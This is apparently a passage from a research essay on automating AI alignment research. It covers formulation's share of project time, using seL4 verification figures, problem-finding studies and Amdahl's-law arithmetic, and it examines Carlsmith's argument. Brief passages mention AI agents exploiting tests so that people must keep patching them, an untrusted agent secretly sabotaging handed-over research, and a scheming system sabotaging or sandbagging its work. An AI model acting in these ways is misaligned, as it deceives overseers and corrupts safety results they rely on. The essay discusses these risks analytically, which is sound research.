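Some individual cases suggest that agents can at least propose questions an alignment researcher would recognise. In one development run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis. The answer would matter to anyone relying on automated alignment researchers. In Zhong and colleagues' review, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed that an AI scientist try to refute its own hypotheses before accepting them. One reviewer gave the proposal the same overall score as a human paper on the same problem, 75 out of 100, and a higher score for soundness.

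The same review also shows that a single expert's opinion may reveal little. The human-written paper *ResearchArena* tests whether an untrusted AI agent has secretly sabotaged the research it hands over, which is a recognisable alignment question. One reviewer gave the paper 25 out of 100 overall and 0 for soundness, and guessed that an AI system had written it.

Si and colleagues could correct first impressions of research ideas in natural language processing by having people carry them out. Alignment researchers can do the same for questions about today's models. For questions about much more capable systems, a completed study may not show whether the question was the right one, because the question's value depends on how systems that don't yet exist will behave. An agent that learned to choose questions from the results of past projects would therefore get little training on the choices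 that matter most. People have the same difficulty, so it supports having more than one party propose and criticise questions more strongly than it supports leaving formulation to people. Wentworth's point about clients would still apply to whoever chose among the proposed questions.

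## How large is the share of formulation, and how far does it limit automation?

As long as people write the task statements, the time this takes limits how much agents can speed up research. The limit depends on formulation's share of the work, which none of the 2026 experiments recorded. There are a few measurements from other fields, the most detailed from software verification, in which people write down exactly what a program should do and then prove that it does.

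### A kernel and its proof

In 2009 researchers in Australia published such a proof for seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs separate from each other, so a bug in it can affect everything on the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole effort took about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. The main items were roughly as follows.

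| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
| Tool for turning the prototype into a detailed specification | 3 person-months |
| Final program in C | 2 person-months |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The abstract specification is the closest equivalent to a task statement, because it describes what each request to the kernel should do without prescribing how. It took 4 of 165 person-months, or about 2%, not counting work on general tools that the team could reuse.

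The share rises to 19% if it includes the translation tool and the prototype, in which the team worked out much of the design. The proof also contained some formulation, because the team had to find more than 150 invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every request, such as that no two objects in memory overlap. The longer of the proof's two stages took 8 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants. Finding the right invariant resembles finding one of Lakatos's hidden lemmas, but proving that the kernel preserves it is ordinary solving, and the team's figures combine the two. Counting all the invariant work as formulation too would raise the share to about 65%.

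The high figure is surely an overestimate, since much of the work on invariants was proof. A 1970s project at UCLA also suggests that writing the specification takes less work than the proofs. After five person-years, the team had finished 90% of the specification for a secure version of Unix but only 20% of the proofs.

A kernel's requirements are unusually easy to state. Engineers had been building similar kernels since the 1990s, so they knew what they wanted from a new one. Each request to the kernel has a definite effect on the computer's memory, and logic can describe that effect completely. Developers can also run the kernel and see whether it is useful. By contrast, a specification of an honest AI system would have to define honesty in a way that covers evasive answers, and it would have to apply to a neural network whose internal workings nobody designed.

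Formulation would be harder in alignment than it was for seL4, but it wouldn't necessarily take a larger share of the work, because the proof would be harder too. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is honest. If stating the problem took 20 times as long as it did for seL4 and solving it took 100 times as long, formulation's share would fall. The seL4 figures show that formulation can be a small part of a difficult project, but they don't provide an estimate of its share in alignment.

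The solvers also changed the statement. During the longer stage of the proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half of these changes corrected bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. So even for a problem this well suited to a precise statement, formulating it was only weakly separable from solving it, although the two sides worked closely together and could settle each change in conversation.

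### Artists who looked for a problem

Psychologists have studied a related skill called problem finding. In 1964 Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students a table of 27 objects. Each student chose some, arranged them and had an hour to draw them. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half the students settled on an arrangement quickly and spent the rest of the hour developing their first idea. The others kept handling and rearranging the objects, erasing and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

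Art critics rated the drawings of the students who had explored longer as more original and more appealing. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that those who had explored longer had been more successful as artists. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether. Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, calls the findings decisive, but 27 people are too few to support that claim. Students who cared more about art might also have both explored longer and persisted longer in a badly paid career.

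The effects within the study varied too. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity*, lists four correlations from it: 0.13, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.54. With so few students, the lower two are compatible with no relationship. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and found correlations from −0.45 to 0.65.

*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between the two (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). The results vary so much that this average describes few of the studies well. In the dissertation on which the article builds, Abdulla attributes almost 99% of this variation to real differences between studies rather than to chance. One large study reported a correlation of 0.99, and without it the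 average falls to 0.196. A statistical test also found signs that small studies with weak results may be missing. The average was 0.36 for writing tasks but 0.16 for science and mathematics, the domain closest to alignment research.

None of these numbers measures formulation's share of the work. A correlation of 0.22 means that differences in problem finding account for about 5% of the differences in creativity between people (0.22² ≈ 0.05). It doesn't measure how much time they spend on it. If every researcher in a laboratory spent 90% of their time on formulation and did it equally well, formulation would explain none of the differences in their success. In another laboratory, formulation might take one afternoon a year, but only the researchers who get it right succeed. The correlation between formulation and success would then be close to 1, even though formulation takes up almost none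 of the hours.

A 1994 study by Rostan came closer to measuring a share. It compared 80 men, all professional artists or scientists, and found that the critically acclaimed ones spent a larger proportion of their time finding a problem than the merely competent ones. This suggests that the share depends on the worker as well as the problem. The results for the art students suggest the same, since some of them spent more than 80% of the same hour exploring. But their exploration included drawing and erasing, so it was partly an attempt at a solution.

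These findings give only modest support to the claim that formulation matters to the value of the result. Most of the studies also compared short exercises with creativity tests, which are a weak proxy for good research.

### The limit on the speed-up

Even without a measured share, simple arithmetic shows what different shares would imply. Let f be the fraction of a project's time that goes into formulation, and suppose that agents make everything else s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes f for the formulation and (1 − f)/s for the rest. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

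speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them.

Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks, and agents now do everything except formulation ten times faster than people. If formulation took 70 weeks, the other 30 shrink to 3, and the project takes 73 weeks, which is only about 1.4 times faster. If formulation took 20 weeks, the other 80 shrink to 8, and the project takes 28 weeks, or about 3.6 times faster.

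| Formulation's share before automation | Speed-up with s = 10 | Speed-up with s = 100 | Upper limit (1/f) | Formulation's share afterwards, with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.9 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 24% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 96% |

The last column matters for claim A. People still spend 20 weeks on formulation in the 28-week project, so its share has risen from 20% to about 71%. Formulation takes more than half the time once f exceeds 1/(s + 1), which is about 9% when agents are ten times faster. A researcher who uses agents every day may therefore report that finding the question is most of the work, while a colleague who did the same research in 2020 would have said the opposite. Claim A may be true of automated research without being evidence about the nature of alignment.

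The table also shows that faster agents help less when formulation takes a larger share of the time. Making agents a hundred times faster than people instead of ten times hardly changes the overall speed-up if formulation takes 70% of the time, but more than triples it if formulation takes 3%.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that people formulate one problem and agents solve it before work on the next begins. A team can instead overlap the work by having people start on the next problem as soon as they hand one over. The 70-week case then produces a result every 70 weeks instead of every 73, and the 20-week case produces one every 20 weeks instead of every 28. This raises the rate of results to the upper limit of 1/f. To exceed that limit, a laboratory needs more people who can formulate problems, and they may be scarce.

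Several projects can also share one formulation. Suppose that formulation took 70 weeks and ten projects use the resulting benchmark. Each project's share is then 7 weeks of formulation, alongside 30 weeks of other work, so formulation falls from 70% of the total to 19%. If agents do the other work ten times faster, each project takes 10 weeks instead of 37, a speedup of 3.7 times, compared with 1.4 times without sharing. Public benchmarks already work this way, as they did for Chen and colleagues. But each project also adjusts its methods to the benchmark's peculiarities, so a shared benchmark gradually loses its value.

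Having to restate the problem can raise or lower the speed-up from automation. Suppose that the first result reveals a flaw in the statement, that people spend half as long correcting it as they did writing it, and that the solver then starts again. If a human solver would have revealed the same flaw, the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.1 in the 20-week case and from 1.4 to 1.5 in the 70-week case, because agents repeat the solving faster than people would. But a human solver who understands the purpose might have avoided a flaw that an agent exploited. In that case, only the project with agents needs the restatement. The project then takes 46 weeks in the 20-week case, and the speed-up falls to 2.2. In the 70-week case, it takes 111 weeks, longer than it would have taken without agents.

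The seL4 team made a change of this kind after finishing the longer stage of the proof. It added a feature that altered less than 5% of the code but broke several established invariants. Verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Agents would reduce the effort such repairs take, but people would still have to decide what the changed statement should be.

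Formulation may also get faster. If agents help people formulate problems in half the time, the speed-up rises from 1.4 to 2.6 in the 70-week case and from 3.6 to 5.6 in the 20-week case. Where formulation dominates, this help increases the speed-up far more than a further tenfold gain in solving would. Agents could provide it without having good taste in questions. Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers could have agents find out how far a direction gets with a given amount of computing, or which details of a method affect its performance. People could then drop a poor question after a day's trial instead of a month's, though they would risk dropping a good one if the agents tried it badly.

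The least realistic assumption is probably that everything except formulation gets faster. People also have to check the results and decide what they mean. If formulation and checking each take 20 weeks of the original 100, and agents do only the other 60 weeks of work ten times faster, the project takes 46 weeks, a speed-up of 2.2. Formulation and checking each take 43% of those 46 weeks, so neither is most of the work. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than proposing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for outcomes, since the agents may then produce methods that people can't follow. They suggest also training agents to be understandable.

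The formula also doesn't measure the value of a result. An agent that finishes in three weeks but produces a misleading safety assessment has not usefully sped up the project.

### Will designing evaluations become the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would spend their time finding data, models and measures on which agents can improve without overfitting. They welcome this because researchers who work on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer and riskier research that needs human judgement more.

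The arithmetic and the experiment both support part of this prediction. Once agents take over the solving, whatever people still do becomes the bottleneck, even if it was a small part of the work before. In the experiment, people had to keep patching the tests against new exploits.

It is less certain that the bottleneck will be evaluation design. Agents may learn to design evaluations, and a newer model is already better than an older one at building its own test sets. Other steps could also turn out to be slower than evaluation design. Wen and colleagues tried their weak-to-strong method on a production model and saw no clear gain, although the small-scale evaluation had worked as intended. They add that a production team also cares whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits the existing software, and neither is easy to express in one score. Even with perfect evaluations, people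 would still have to judge what the results together imply about a system's safety, which Bowkis and colleagues consider a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

Researchers also disagree about how much judgement it takes to choose ideas. A common argument against automated researchers is that they lack research taste. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different directions may do as well. For instance, an elegant statistical method might do worse than simply training a model on its own predictions. This reply is reasonable when each attempt takes little time and computing power and a program scores it. It doesn't extend to choosing the score, because a laboratory that tried a hundred definitions of alignment would need another measure to decide which gave the best result.

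### Making more work measurable

Laboratories could respond to the limit by turning more alignment questions into tasks where agents can measure their own progress. Some of these tasks, such as training a more honest model, would improve alignment directly. Others would help indirectly. For example, an agent could search for better ways to filter harmful examples out of training data, scored by how much misalignment falls per example removed. Or a researcher could spend a few hours stating a hypothesis about which training environments make a model misbehave more broadly, then leave agents to build and test hundreds of environments.

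The second example is attractive because the agents supply evidence for or against a claim that a person already understands. The agents could build far more environments than a person could, which would strengthen the evidence in either direction, provided that they don't select the ones that support the hypothesis.

The filtering score shows how easily such a conversion goes wrong. Suppose one filter removes 10 examples and lowers the rate of misaligned behaviour by 1 percentage point, while another removes 1,000 and lowers it by 30 points. The first scores 0.1 points per example removed and the second 0.03, so an agent would prefer the first, even though it leaves nearly all the misalignment in place. A designer could fix this by setting a minimum reduction. Hidden validation data and decoys that reveal cheating would help against some exploits, but they wouldn't prevent this mistake,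 because the agent wouldn't have cheated.

Success at this could also strengthen the drift towards whatever AI makes easy to study, which Ting and colleagues worry about. If 10% of the important questions can be scored reliably and a field assigns all its agents to them, it will publish many more results while the other 90% advance at the old pace. That could still be a good use of agents, as long as researchers spend the time it frees on the other questions.

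### From empirical research to the rest

Carlsmith made a more ambitious argument in 2025, that the measurable part of alignment could help to automate the remainder. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- "Number-go-up" research has a clear quantitative measure, such as how often a model hacks its reward.
- Normal science relies on experiments whose results people have to interpret. They ask whether an experiment was well designed, which explanation fits the data and what to test next.
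- Conceptual research can't be tested by experiment or checked by formal methods before people need to rely on it. They can only think about it and argue.

The same work can move between these kinds. The 2018 proposal for debate was conceptual when it appeared and became testable once language models could produce arguments. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research in his sense, because it made predictions that astronomers could check.

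His category of conceptual research overlaps with formulation, since it includes clarifying threats and making vague concepts precise. But it also includes safety cases, which combine many finished results. So the share of conceptual research is not the same as f, and someone could accept that conceptual work is the hard part of alignment without accepting claim A.

Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and probably much easier, and it would then help with the rest. His argument for getting there runs as follows:

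1. People have a good record of evaluating experimental science, and much alignment research resembles it.
2. AI systems are easier to automate safely in areas where people can evaluate their work.
3. So developers can probably automate empirical alignment research before conceptual research.
4. A large amount of automated empirical research could improve the methods for evaluating AI work in general. Agents could test ways of helping people judge difficult answers, develop tools that read a model's internal activity, and study how behaviour in checkable areas carries over to others.
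5. Better methods of evaluation would make it possible to automate conceptual research too.

Automating the fast part of the work would eventually speed up formulation, the slow part. This would remove the limit of 1/f, which holds only while formulation stays at its old speed.

The 2026 experiments strengthen the argument as it applies to number-go-up research but weaken its third step as it applies to normal science. Agents did very well when they had a score. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where they had none, they fell short on choices that Carlsmith includes in normal science, such as what to measure and when to stop. Two papers aren't enough to settle this, and companies have strong financial reasons to improve these abilities because biology and medicine also need them.

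Carlsmith acknowledges that the fourth and fifth steps are difficult because researchers can test whether a method helps people judge conceptual arguments only if they already know how good those arguments are. Such cases are rare in philosophy or forecasting the distant future, and experts even disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Researchers could study the method on easier questions, but they would then have to judge whether the results carry over to harder ones. He also accepts that some methods may be of limited help. A large team without physics training probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, however carefully someone divided the task or however well two AI systems debated the result.

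He also gives reasons for optimism. An argument can get criticism within minutes, while an experiment may take months, so conceptual research might be easier to automate in that respect. In his own field, philosophy, he already found AI systems better than most bright undergraduates. He also tentatively expects that reaching the level of top human researchers won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested. If he is wrong, developers would need help with conceptual work before they had an AI system they could trust to give it.

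Two other failures could defeat the plan even if people can evaluate the research of honest systems. A scheming AI system might sabotage its work or deliberately do it badly. Developers might also run out of time, because agents speed up the research that makes AI systems more capable. Suppose formulation takes 20% of the time in capabilities research and 70% in alignment, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. Two projects that each took 100 weeks would then take 28 and 73. These shares are invented, but capabilities researchers do have more reliable measures to aim at. Under these numbers, developers would have to hold back capabilities for 45 weeks per project to let alignment keep pace. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if automation succeeds, though he doubts that developers will manage very much of it.
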